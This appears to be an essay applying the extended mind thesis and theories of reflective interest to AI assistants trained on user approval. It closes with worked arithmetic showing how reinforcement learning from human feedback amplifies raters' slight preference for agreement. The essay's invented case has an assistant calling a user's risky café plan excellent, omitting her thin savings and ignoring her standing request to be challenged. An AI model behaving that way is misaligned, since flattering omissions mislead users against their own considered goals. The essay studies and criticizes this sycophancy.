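# Approval-optimized AI assistants as parts of a user's mind: momentary approval and reflective interests

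## The extended mind and the assistant that learns to please

The extended mind thesis is the claim that things outside the body can be literal parts of a person's mind when they play the right role in thought and action. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed it in 1998, with a notebook as their main example. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, restate it as the view that resources outside the organism can sometimes be part of the physical basis of a human mental state. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) describes building thinking systems that are part biological and part non-biological as basic human nature.

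AI assistants are a new kind of case for the extended mind thesis. Unlike a notebook, which returns what its owner wrote in it, an assistant composes new answers. Developers commonly train it on people's ratings of earlier answers, so it tends to produce what people like to read. Because people sometimes like an answer at first and regret it after thought, such an assistant may not serve its user's own ends, even when it seems to. Whether it can be part of its user's mind, and whether it would be a good part, depends on what the thesis requires and on what it means to serve a person's ends.

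### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) starts from the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape mentally, which takes about a second, or press a button that rotates it on the screen, which takes about three tenths of a second, including the time to select the button. The psychologists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who supplied these figures, also found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits before they try to place it. If a future player had a brain implant that rotated shapes as fast as the button does, it would seem natural to count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. The button does the same work, and the only obvious difference is that it does so outside the skull.

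Clark and Chalmers conclude that whether a process is cognitive should not depend on whether it happens inside the skull. Under their rule, now called the "parity principle", a process outside the head counts as cognitive if it would count as cognitive inside it.

A sceptic could accept that processes such as rotating a shape can extend outside the head and still hold that beliefs and desires stay inside it, so Clark and Chalmers add a second example. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere, writing down what he learns and looking it up when he needs it. When he hears of the same exhibition, he finds the museum's address in his notebook and walks there.

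Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she called it to mind. Most of anyone's beliefs are like that: they sit in memory, out of consciousness, until something calls for them. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto's entry does for him exactly what the stored memory does for Inga, so he also believed it before he opened the notebook, and part of that belief was on paper. (They leave open whether conscious experience ever extends beyond the head.)

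The usual reply is that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and forms a belief about the address itself when he reads it. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later defence of the thesis, Clark calls this reply the "Otto 2-step" and points out that nobody describes Inga as believing that her memory holds the address, consulting it and then forming a belief about the street. The extra step would explain nothing. Otto uses his notebook as habitually as Inga uses her memory, so the extra step explains nothing in his case either.

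How far does this go? Clark and Chalmers draw four conditions from Otto's case, now known as the trust-and-glue conditions:

1. Otto uses the notebook constantly: he seldom acts on a matter it covers without looking there first.
2. He can get at its contents easily.
3. He accepts what he finds there automatically, without stopping to check it.
4. He consciously endorsed each entry at some time in the past, and the entry is there because he did.

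Clark and Chalmers were unsure of the fourth condition, past endorsement, because a person can perhaps acquire a belief from something seen too briefly to notice or from tampering with memory. Clark gives only the first three conditions when he restates them in *Memento's Revenge*. He also sharpens the one about automatic acceptance by saying that the person should not usually scrutinize the information critically, as people do with one another's opinions. Clark thinks a book in his home library fails this test. Google on a phone also fails, because people don't simply take search results as true. Other people usually fail too.

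Clark and Chalmers allow that in an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's beliefs may do for the other what the notebook does for Otto, and that a waiter at a favourite restaurant might hold a regular customer's beliefs about which meals the customer likes best. So an assistant is not ruled out just because it converses. But conversing does make automatic acceptance the condition to watch, since an assistant's answer reads much more like someone's opinion than like a line in one's own handwriting.

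None of the four conditions requires the information to be true or to do the person any good. Clark and Chalmers make the first point with Twin Otto, who is the same as Otto from the skin inward but once wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake. Twin Otto believes that the museum is on 51st Street, and he walks there. The notebook is wrong, but it still contains his belief. A defender of the thesis therefore cannot exclude a flattering assistant merely by showing that it misleads, since brains also mislead people.

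### Degrees of integration

Clark and Chalmers say that the notion of belief applies less and less as a case loses the features of Otto's, so they did not treat their conditions as a sharp boundary. Someone who always checks a personal organizer before acting is close to Otto, while someone who often answers "I don't know" without checking is less like him.

Heersmink (2014) later developed this point in *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems*. He also thinks the parity principle is wrong to focus on similarity between the outer resource and the inner process, since people mostly use tools for what brains do badly. Written notes, for example, stay unchanged, while brain memory blends old information with new. On this view, which Heersmink takes from the philosopher John Sutton, the outer part complements the inner part, and the useful question is how closely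 the two work together. This approach suits an AI assistant better than a search for similarity, because an assistant that can summarize a lease in four seconds is unlike anything in its user's head.

Heersmink proposes eight dimensions, each a matter of degree, and uses Otto to illustrate most of them.

| Dimension | What varies | Otto and his notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Information flow | The direction, amount and speed of exchange between person and resource | Otto writes entries and later reads them back |
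| Reliability | How dependably the person can reach the information | He carries the notebook everywhere |
| Durability | How long the relation lasts and how often it recurs | It is permanent |
| Trust | Whether the person takes the information to be true | He wrote it, so he accepts it |
| Procedural transparency | How little attention it takes to use the resource | He looks things up by habit |
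| Informational transparency | How easily the person understands the contents | The words are his own |
| Individualization | How closely the resource fits this one person | It is useful to Otto and to hardly anyone else |
| Transformation | How far use changes the person's brain and skills, or the resource | His routines have grown up around it |

A pairing of person and tool that scores high on all eight dimensions is a clear case of extension, and one that scores low on all eight is a clear case of outside help, with a wide grey area between. Heersmink does not present the dimensions as necessary and sufficient conditions, and does not rank them. A person and a tool can also become more tightly integrated over months of use.

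On the dimension of information flow, Heersmink distinguishes between a road sign, which only gives information, a notebook, which gives back what its owner put in, and the draft of an academic paper, where what the writer puts down shapes what they think of next. The last kind of exchange is reciprocal and binds person and resource most closely. A long conversation with an assistant is also reciprocal, so on this dimension it binds person and resource more closely than Otto's notebook does.

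Trust is a more awkward measure. Heersmink, following the philosopher Santiago Arango-Muñoz, lists coherence with existing beliefs among people's reasons for trusting outside information. A belief-confirming resource is anything a person consults that tends to support what they already think, such as a partisan newspaper or a friend who always takes their side. The more it confirms its user's beliefs, the more readily the user accepts what it returns, and the higher it scores for trust on a scale that is supposed to measure how close it is to being part of the user's mind. A high trust score is therefore poor evidence that the resource is trustworthy.

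Heersmink also describes a television advertisement in which a parent shops from a list on a phone while a child at home adds treats to it from the desktop computer. On a paper list, someone else's handwriting would reveal the additions. An AI assistant is even more open to changes by others, because its developer can change how it answers every user at once.

Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, likewise places these cases on a spectrum, with Otto's notebook near one end and a visitor's metro map much further down. The eight dimensions leave out Osler's further point that people use a chatbot as a tool for thinking and at the same time experience it as a conversation partner, or "quasi-Other". When two people reminisce about an evening, each supplies details and confirms the other's memories. An assistant, unlike Otto's notebook, can give similar confirmation, including of a belief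 that the user brought to it.

### Approval, interest and agreement

An approval-optimized assistant is an AI assistant trained to produce answers that people rate highly or prefer. These ratings measure momentary approval, which is the user's favourable reaction to an answer when they read it. A person's reflective interest is what they would want for themselves after informed, unhurried thought. Reflective endorsement means accepting an answer, a habit or an influence on oneself after such thought.

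Momentary approval and reflective interests usually go together. Someone who asks how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth likes the answer, and would like it just as much a week later with a clean tablecloth. The two diverge when the pleasant answer differs from the useful one, as when someone shows a first novel to a friend. In a 2021 passage quoted in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra addressed this gap by describing sycophants as people who do whatever makes you "short-term happy", regardless of what follows later.

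Sycophancy is agreement, praise or validation given because the user will like it, whether or not it is warranted. Researchers have not settled on one definition. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) notes that the term is ambiguous, and that Lim and Lee changed "sycophancy" to "agreeableness bias" between two drafts of the same paper in 2024. Much of the earlier work tied the term to error. According to *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), that work called a model sycophantic when it fitted its response to the user's beliefs even where those were illogical or inaccurate, and researchers tested for this by giving models false premises and checking whether they accepted them.

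That works for arithmetic but badly for advice, because "you should take the job" can't be checked against a known correct answer. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) offers a definition that fits advice better: an assistant is sycophantic when it puts affirming the user's beliefs, preferences or self-image ahead of its own independent judgement or a correction it ought to make. A sycophantic answer need not be false. Warmth, politeness and genuine agreement don't count as sycophancy as long as they don't compromise the assistant's judgement.

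Users are often right, and an assistant should then agree with them. If a user correctly works out that a loan will cost them £4,000 in interest, an assistant that confirms the figure has done its job. Disagreeing with every user would be no more honest than flattering every user. Agreement is unwarranted when the assistant agrees because the user wants it to, rather than on the merits of the case. One rough check is to keep the facts fixed and change the user's mood. If the assistant praises a plan when the user is elated but lists the risks of the same plan when the user is gloomy, it is following the user's mood.

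An assistant may change its answer because the first was a guess or because the user had a good point. Kim and colleagues, according to *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, nonetheless treat a model's first answer as its real assessment and any later shift as sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses a better test, counting a reversal as sycophancy only when the user pushed back without adding information, arguments or context.

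Most forms of sycophancy in the same taxonomy don't look like flattery. Besides open agreement, it includes omitting concerns that would be uncomfortable to raise, steering the user towards a preferred conclusion under the cover of a "balanced" answer, deferring to the user's judgement when the assistant should engage critically, and matching the user's certainty when the evidence supports less. A reader who sees only one answer can easily miss all of these. *Institutional AI* (2026) remarks that sycophancy "hides inside helpfulness": agreeable answers look cooperative and kind, so they pass the usual tests of helpfulness even when they are inaccurate or work against the user's long-run interests.

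### Nadia's café

Nadia, an invented user, has spent two years with an approval-optimized assistant that remembers what she has typed across conversations. Its memory covers her job, her savings, her friends and most of her plans. On several quiet evenings she has told it that she talks herself into things, and that she wants it to challenge her when she brings it a weak plan. One night she comes home excited because she has seen an empty shop, and she wants to hand in her notice on Monday and open a café. She asks the assistant for its opinion, and it answers that the plan is excellent.

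The plan is weak. Nadia has no figure for the rent, and her savings, which are recorded in the assistant's memory, would last about four months. The assistant openly agrees with her but makes a serious omission, and its answer is as confident as she is. If she had a signed lease at a fair rent and two years of savings, the same answer might have been exactly right. She is delighted with the answer and would give it the highest rating.

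It is hard to say who has wronged Nadia. Nobody has overridden her, as a relative might by hiding her resignation letter, and nobody is like the estate agent who praises the shop because he wants the commission. The company behind the assistant profits if she keeps paying for it, but the case would be just as odd if a charity ran it at a loss. The assistant was trained to satisfy people like Nadia, and she is satisfied. But her considered goal, which she had stated plainly more than once, was to have her weak plans challenged, and the answer did nothing to further it. An assistant that had kept to her request would probably have pleased her less that night.

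One might reply that she has changed her mind, or that a person can want tough friends in general but encouragement for one evening. Both wishes are hers, and theories of reflective interest disagree about why the calm one should carry more weight than the excited one.

Nadia comes close to meeting the first three trust-and-glue conditions of the extended mind thesis, because she consults the assistant before most decisions, has it within reach all day and seldom checks what it tells her. She meets the fourth condition, past endorsement, for only some of its contents. She endorsed the facts about her savings and the request to be challenged when she entered them, so those entries are much like the ones in Otto's notebook. She had never endorsed the verdict on the café, because it did not exist until that evening. If the stored request counts as one of her own standing desires, then one part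 of her extended mind has ignored a desire stored in another, a kind of conflict that is also familiar within a single head.

Clark and Chalmers suggest that, if they are right, interfering with someone's surroundings may in some cases have the same moral significance as interfering with the person. A developer who trains Nadia's assistant to please would then be interfering with her mind, rather than just selling her a poor adviser.

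The assistant may be one of three things to her. It may be a good extension of her mind that takes up her own ideas and enthusiasms and helps her act on them, much as a confident temperament would. It may be a distorting extension, as much a part of her mind as Otto's notebook is of his, that makes her thinking worse as a bias of her own would. Or it may be an outside source that tends to agree with her and is not part of her mind at all, in which case she ought to weigh its opinion of the café as she would a stranger's.

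## What counts as a person's reflective interest

Nadia wanted two conflicting things from her assistant. On quiet evenings she asked it to challenge her weak plans, but on the night of the café she wanted to hear that her plan was excellent. The request to be challenged looks closer to her reflective interest than the wish for praise. Philosophers and economists give different reasons why such a request should count for more, and those reasons sometimes lead to different answers.

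### Desires about desires

In a 1971 paper quoted in course notes from Pomona College, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt granted that other animals have desires, make choices and perhaps even deliberate. But it seemed to him that only people also have desires about their desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as quit a job. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or to be free of, a first-order desire.

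Frankfurt cared most about second-order volitions, the kind of second-order desire in which you want a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, someone wants to want to concentrate on their work. They would not be content with a faint desire to concentrate that was always weaker than their desire to watch television. By contrast, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand her patients better, without ever wanting to act on it, in which case she has a second-order desire but no second-order volition.

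Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants to stay off it, and he wants to act on the second desire. Frankfurt's "wanton" addict has the same conflicting desires but no preference about which one he acts on. If both take the drug, only the unwilling addict has acted against the desire he wanted to act on.

Nadia resembles the unwilling addict. She likes encouragement, but when she asked the assistant to challenge her, she was asking not to be ruled by that liking. By praising the plan, the assistant strengthened the desire she had wanted to keep in check. If she had never minded which mood she made decisions in, Frankfurt's account would give no reason to prefer the calm one, and if she were happy to be a person who gets carried away, it would favour the praise. The rent is irrelevant on his account, and a second-order volition can rest on bad information as easily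 as any other desire can.

Another difficulty is where the higher desire gets its authority. On the night of the café, Nadia may well have wanted to be the kind of woman who takes a leap, which is also a second-order desire. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon observes that Frankfurt's later articles take up this kind of conflict, and that in them a person has the will she wants when she identifies wholeheartedly with some of the higher-order elements rather than others. That helps with a person who is half-hearted about one side. It helps less with Nadia, because someone who has just seen an empty shop tends to feel wholehearted about taking the leap.

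### The fully informed adviser

The philosopher Peter Railton starts from a different doubt, that of a person who wants something and wonders whether it is really good for them. In a passage quoted in *Ideal Decisions* (2005), he writes that such a person typically feels that they know too little about the thing, about themselves or about the world, or that they are not thinking well about what they do know. Nadia should have had most of these doubts about the café.

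Railton's remedy, which *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) sets out in his own words, starts with an actual person, A, and an imagined version of them, A+. A+ has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, has full knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances, and makes no mistakes in choosing means to ends. A's good is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to be in A's actual position.

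Railton's A+ gives advice to the actual person rather than reporting her own wishes, and the difference matters. An informed Nadia would already know the rent, so she would not need an assistant to warn her about it. If we judged Nadia's good by what the informed Nadia wants for herself, we would reach the absurd conclusion that warnings do Nadia no good, when the informed Nadia doesn't want them only because she already knows what they would tell her. Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy. A+ would not want a warning for herself, but she would want the actual Nadia to want one.

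Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls and Richard Brandt gave related accounts, which Rosati (1995) groups with Railton's as "Ideal Advisor" accounts. They differ in how they use the information. As Loeb (1995) describes him, Brandt applies it directly to the desire, which is rational only if it would survive roughly the fullest possible criticism by facts and logic. After reading her bank statement repeatedly, Nadia might still want to run a café but no longer want to resign on Monday.

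An informed adviser would know a great deal about Nadia as well as about the shop. If blunt criticism made her abandon good plans along with bad ones, the adviser might want her to want something gentler than the challenge she asked for. Her request is therefore evidence of her reflective interest, without settling what it is. (Whether anyone else may act on the adviser's verdict against her wishes is a separate question, about paternalism.)

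### The planner and the doer

Economists found the same conflict in how people save. In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, Shefrin and Thaler (1978) asked why people joined Christmas clubs, savings schemes that for many years paid no interest. People also pay for pension plans they cannot leave and for "fat farms" that do not feed them, although in standard consumer theory nobody gains by restricting their own choices.

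The economist Robert Strotz had already given part of an answer, that a preference between two rewards can reverse as they draw near. Suppose someone divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days they must wait for it. £50 today is worth 50 and £80 tomorrow is worth 40, so they take the £50. Ten days earlier, the £50 was worth about 4.5 and the £80 about 6.7, so they planned to wait for the £80. If they discounted by the same percentage for every day of delay, the ratio between the two values would never change and they would keep to their plan.

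Shefrin and Thaler add a conflict within the person at a single moment. They model an individual as an organization with one planner and a series of doers, one for each period of life. The doer for period t controls spending in that period, draws satisfaction Z<sub>t</sub> from it and cares about no other period. Without restraint, the first doer would borrow against the person's whole future income and spend it at once. The planner does no spending, and its preferences, V(Z<sub>1</sub>, Z<sub>2</sub>, …, Z<sub>T</sub>), rank the ways of spreading satisfaction among the doers.

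The planner can restrain a doer with a rule, such as a ban on borrowing, or by making spending less enjoyable, which Shefrin and Thaler compare to guilt. Guilt also spoils what the doer does consume, so the planner adds it only until the loss to the present doer equals the gain to the later ones. Rules avoid that loss but work poorly when something unexpected happens. In an article for Chicago Booth, Thaler illustrates the model with dinner guests who were happy when he took away a bowl of cashews, although they had been free to stop eating them.

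Better information would not have helped the guests, who already knew that dinner was coming. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), in its summary of Thaler's work, also separates self-control from calculation, noting that people may fail to carry out their best plan even when they can work out what it is. On this point the planner and doer model differs from Railton's account, in which the adviser's main advantage is knowledge.

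In these terms, Nadia's request to be challenged is a rule that her planner made for a later doer. Ulysses, whom Shefrin and Thaler quote, had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely, and told his crew to tighten the ropes if he begged for release. Nadia's assistant obeyed the doer instead, as if the crew had untied Ulysses when he begged. Her rule was also weak by Shefrin and Thaler's standards, since they recommend simple rules that leave the doer nothing to interpret. "Challenge my weak plans" requires someone to decide which plans are weak. "Before you give an opinion on anything that costs more than a month's pay, list what could go wrong" would have been harder to evade.

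The planner's preferences don't deserve more weight just because they come earlier. Shefrin and Thaler describe a man who at three in the afternoon prefers fish for dinner but at dinner time prefers meat. If he shops at three and knows that his preference will change, he has no basis yet for choosing between them. They contrast him with a diner who always orders too much because he is hungry and can smell the kitchen. The diner recognizes this as a bias, so it makes sense for him to phone in his order in the afternoon. Nadia has said that she talks herself into things, so her case is closer to the diner's. Even so, the planner counts the doers' satisfactions, so her pleasure that evening has some weight, though not much against an empty bank account in four months.

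### Lives that no single adviser could compare

Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that defining a person's good by their fully informed preferences is unworkable. Rosati criticizes this approach on two grounds, which Norlin (1995) describes in a review of her paper.

Norlin first objects that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and an ideal adviser may care about other things. The adviser needs empathy to understand how it hurts friends to have their faults pointed out. If the actual person has no empathy, the adviser's concern for those friends may not matter to that person. Norlin compares this with someone who hates chocolate, who has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving version of themselves would want them to.

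Rosati then questions whether such an adviser could exist. It is easy to imagine choosing between two flavours of ice cream, because eating either one leaves the eater's tastes as they were. It is harder to imagine choosing between a life of close attention to other people and a life of cheerful obtuseness, because each life cultivates some sensibilities and destroys others. Only the sort of person who leads one of these lives can fully appreciate it. To fully appreciate both, an adviser would have to change so completely between them that no stable personality would be left to prefer either.

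Nadia might spend the next twenty years running a café or staying in her present office job. One could try to defend the idea of an adviser by supposing that the adviser lives both lives in turn. If she remembers the office while she runs the café, she is not living the life Nadia would live, because Nadia would have only the café. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she has to compare them afterwards from memory, and her character at that point may suit one life better than the other.

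*Ideal Decisions* adapts a question from Plato's *Euthyphro*: is something in my interest because my ideal self would choose it, or would my ideal self choose it because it is in my interest? The answer determines how much it matters if no coherent ideal self is possible. If the choice is what makes something good, then nothing would count as good on this account. If the choice only tracks what is good on other grounds, we would lose one way of finding out what is good.

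*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* drops the comparison. It holds that how good a life is for a person depends on how they feel about it while leading it, and that how they would have felt about a life they never led is irrelevant. This view avoids the problem of the chameleon adviser, but it gives little guidance to someone who is still deciding which life to lead.

Defenders of informed desire have less drastic replies. Norlin points out that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine an ideal adviser leads to trouble, not that such an adviser is impossible. He also notes that her arguments apply only to accounts on which the adviser knows everything about the options. If "informed" means knowing all that the person is able to know, the adviser no longer has to live every life. Rosati herself writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware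 of the available information. She also charges that informed-desire accounts tie people to their current motives and so cannot handle questions about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals are part of their motivational system, so an informed adviser would take them into account.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, adds the restriction that a fully informed self cannot want the actual person to want something it would be irrational for them to want. Judging this requires specifying how they could rationally come to want it. Suppose that, by a fluke, the café would flourish. An all-knowing adviser would know this, but could not want Nadia to want to resign on Monday because of a feeling. The adviser could want her to ask about the rent, look at the street on a wet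 Tuesday and come to want the café on that basis. The assistant's "excellent" would therefore still have been the wrong answer, even though the café would have succeeded by luck.

With these changes, the informed-desire account seems good enough for most of what people ask an assistant. Nadia's choice between resigning on Monday and resigning after she sees the lease is much more like choosing ice cream than like choosing a character. Rosati's objection still applies to the larger question of whether Nadia would be better off as a café owner.

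### The chooser underneath

Economists who want to help people choose better often try to work out what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited ability to reason and perfect self-control. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that this method assumes a consistent inner chooser whose decisions are distorted by psychological errors, and that psychology gives no reason to believe such a chooser exists.

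In some experiments, people's choices are plainly inconsistent. In one, students who chose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. In another, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Whatever the delivery time, they were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack when choosing in the late afternoon, when most would be hungry, than just after lunch. Neither the wording of the mug choice nor the workers' hunger a week before delivery should matter. But we cannot tell from these results whether $3.12 or $7.12 is the mistake, or whether the workers truly prefer the healthy snack or the unhealthy one.

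Better reasoning may not reveal a person's reflective interest, though it is usually expected to. Infante and colleagues give the example of Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings together with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how fruit affects his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not settle which is worth more to him. He still feels drawn to whatever is at the front of the counter, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. If a truly rational person must have a fixed preference, SuperReasoner would have to invent one, and it would hardly be a preference Joe had all along.

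The objection is also a problem for the planner, because Shefrin and Thaler simply assume that the planner's preferences are coherent. Infante and colleagues accept that two-system models may suit a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit, but doubt that they suit everyday inconsistency. They also think it does not help to identify the inner chooser with slow, reflective thinking. Reflection evolved as an addition to older, automatic processes, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to work without them.

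They concede that a customer who picks the more expensive of two tariffs for exactly the same energy has made a mistake, since everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. The missing rent and thin savings in Nadia's plan are mistakes of this kind, and we can see this without any view about her true self. How much security she should give up for a café is more like the question about cake and fruit, and it may have no hidden answer.

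Some defenders accept the criticism of the inner agent and stop relying on the idea. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns how well their attitudes fit together. Purified preferences can then be those that would make a person's attitudes coherent, without assuming that a flawless reasoner inside them already holds those preferences. Infante and colleagues also allow a more practical version, which they call regularization. A doctor deciding for an unconscious patient may tidy the patient's inconsistent survey answers into a usable model, as long as the doctor doesn't claim to have found what the patient really wanted. Similarly, one could tidy Nadia's scattered remarks into a standing instruction without treating it as a discovery about her.

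### Comparing two actual judgements

A more modest reply relies on judgements Nadia actually makes, rather than those of an ideal self. She can judge the assistant's answer on the night and again a month later, with the lease in front of her. If she takes back the first judgement and can say why, we have learned something about her interests.

The statistician Leonard Savage once did this to himself, as Infante and colleagues recount. He was offered two hypothetical choices between gambles:

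| | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Situation 2 | 11% chance of $500,000 | 10% chance of $2,500,000 |

Savage preferred the certain $500,000 in Situation 1 and the chance of $2,500,000 in Situation 2. This embarrassed him, because the two choices together violated his own theory of rational decision. So he rewrote the gambles as a lottery with a hundred tickets. In each situation, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever option he took, so only the other 11 mattered. On those 11 tickets, the two situations were identical. He preferred the safer option there, so he reversed his choice in Situation 2 and felt that he had corrected an error.

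Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they deny that Savage's reasoning had to lead to the one correct answer. Someone else might have reflected just as carefully and changed the other choice. This limits the modest reply, because a considered change of mind doesn't reveal a preference the person had all along. It does show which judgement they now endorse, and the reasons they give can be good or bad. That judgement and those reasons may be enough for evaluating an assistant.

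### Contrasts that come apart

So far, "momentary" and "reflective" have stood for several different contrasts. One is between a judgement made at the time and one made earlier or later. Nadia's calm request came weeks before her excitement, while her view of the lease would come weeks after it. Another contrast is between having less information and having more. Waiting doesn't by itself give a person more information. Nadia could wait a month, learn nothing about the rent and lose interest in the café because it has rained, while an experienced shopkeeper might see within ten seconds that the site is hopeless.

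Frankfurt draws a different contrast, between wanting an answer and wanting to be a person who gets such answers. A poet may know exactly how good her poem is, and think the same of it next week, but still want her assistant to praise it. She might also dislike being someone who looks for praise every evening. Learning more about the poem or waiting longer would not reveal that objection.

A person's momentary wish is sometimes wiser than their earlier, considered one. Suppose Daniel is training for a marathon and, after careful thought, tells his assistant never to let him talk himself out of a run. One evening, halfway through a run, his chest feels tight and he wants the assistant to tell him to stop. His instruction was calm and sincere, and it came first. It also had no exceptions, which Shefrin and Thaler count as a merit in a rule. But he gave it before his chest felt tight, and an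 assistant that held him to it could do him serious harm.

What Daniel wanted in the moment was also his reflective interest, because Railton's adviser would side with his alarm, and so would Daniel himself a day later. The alarm responds to something his plan left out, so his wish isn't a weakness that his better self must overrule. Infante and colleagues point out that automatic processes are older than conscious reflection and ought to produce reasonably successful action without its help. An assistant that always gave priority to people's calmest instructions would get cases like Daniel's wrong.

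### Three tests

The contrasts suggest three tests that one can apply to an actual answer. None of them requires an ideal self, and they can disagree.

The test of delayed judgement is whether the person still approves of the answer once the mood in which they asked has passed. Nadia might reread it a month later and wish it had mentioned the rent. She has to judge the answer rather than how things turned out, since bad advice can look wise if the café succeeds by luck. Experiments with delayed ratings have the same problem. A month's delay also doesn't help if the person is still in the same mood or has learned nothing.

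The test of informed judgement gives Nadia information that the delay may not. She is told what the answer left out, including how soon her savings would run out, and then asked whether she still thinks it a good answer. "Informed" should be taken in Norlin's modest sense, as covering what she could reasonably find out and take in, because nobody can tell her how twenty years behind a counter would change her. She can take this test the same evening. If she still approves after hearing the figures, the case that the answer failed her is much weaker, though excitement can make people dismiss figures too easily.

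The remaining test is whether she endorses the way the influence works. An MIT lecture on Frankfurt's account gives the example of hypnosis. Someone who acts on a desire that a hypnotist implanted against their wishes is not acting freely, but someone who paid a hypnotist to stop them wanting cigarettes, because they thought it the best way to quit, presumably is. The technique may be the same in both cases, but only the second person wanted it used on them.

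For Nadia, this means explaining that training on people's ratings has tilted the assistant towards answers they enjoy. She might accept that for some purposes, such as cheering her up before an interview, but she is unlikely to accept it for deciding whether to resign. Her acceptance would count for less if years of agreeable answers had shaped it, so it matters when and how she gives it. Her request to be challenged is fairly good evidence of what she would accept, because she made it when she had no plan to defend or praise to lose.

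## How training on approval produces agreement

Nadia's assistant leans towards answers that people enjoy because its developer trained it on people's ratings of its earlier answers. Even if those people chose the agreeable answer only slightly more often than the frank one, training can turn that slight preference into a strong habit.

### From comparisons to a habit

A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of books, articles and websites. Developers then turn it into an assistant, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) describes this method. People rank several answers to the same request. Developers use these rankings to train a reward model, a program that scores an answer by predicting how much people will like it. They then adjust the assistant until it tends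 to produce high-scoring answers.

Developers commonly turn choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which only the difference between two rewards matters:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

Suppose a user describes a plan that rests on a mistake, and the assistant can only agree with the plan or point out the mistake. Before training on approval, it agrees 30% of the time. Raters prefer the agreeable answer 55% of the time, so the reward for agreeing is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

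If the assistant pursued reward and nothing else, it would now always agree. Developers try to prevent this, partly because a reward model is only a rough guide, and an assistant under enough pressure can find answers that score well for bad reasons. They hold the assistant near its starting behaviour by training it to maximize

average reward − β × distance from the starting behaviour

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(trained probability / starting probability) over the trained assistant's answers. β is the amount subtracted from the reward for each unit of distance. The smaller β is, the further training can move the assistant from where it began to increase the reward.

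At the best compromise, nothing is gained by moving a little more probability from one answer to the other. That happens when reward − β × ln(trained probability / starting probability) is the same for both answers. Rearranging gives the standard result, which holds for any number of answers:

trained probability is proportional to starting probability × exp(reward/β)

With β at 0.1 and a reward advantage of 0.2 for the agreeable answer, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. This raises the odds from 0.43 (30 to 70) to about 3.2, a probability of 76%. The assistant stops there because moving further from the original model would increase the penalty by more than the reward. Moving from 30% to 76% adds about 0.092 to the average reward and incurs a penalty of 0.045. Moving from 30% to 100% would add 0.140 but incur a penalty of 0.120.

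Forty-five raters in every hundred preferred the correction, but only about 24 users in every hundred now receive it. The result depends heavily on β and on the raters, as these figures for the same 30% starting point show:

| Raters who prefer the agreeable answer | Agreement after training, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 26% | 5% | 1% |
| 52% | 32% | 49% | 68% |
| 55% | 34% | 76% | 96% |
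| 60% | 39% | 96% | 99.9% |

Training amplifies whatever preference the raters have. If they slightly prefer frankness, as in the top row, the same arithmetic shows that training nearly eliminates agreement with the mistake.

A developer can produce a similar effect without retraining the assistant by having it draft several answers and showing the user the one with the highest reward. With four drafts, the user sees a correction only if all four are corrections, which happens 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or 24%, of the time. Agreement again reaches 76%, but here it would do so no matter how slightly raters preferred agreement.

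### When agreement earns the higher reward

Real assistants can agree or disagree in many ways, some much better than others. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that when a user's message reveals a false belief, training increases agreement with that belief if and only if the agreeing answers have a higher average exp(reward/β) than the correcting ones, with each answer weighted by its probability before training. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so a large β in their paper means strong pressure.) When the pressure is weak, comparing the average rewards is enough.

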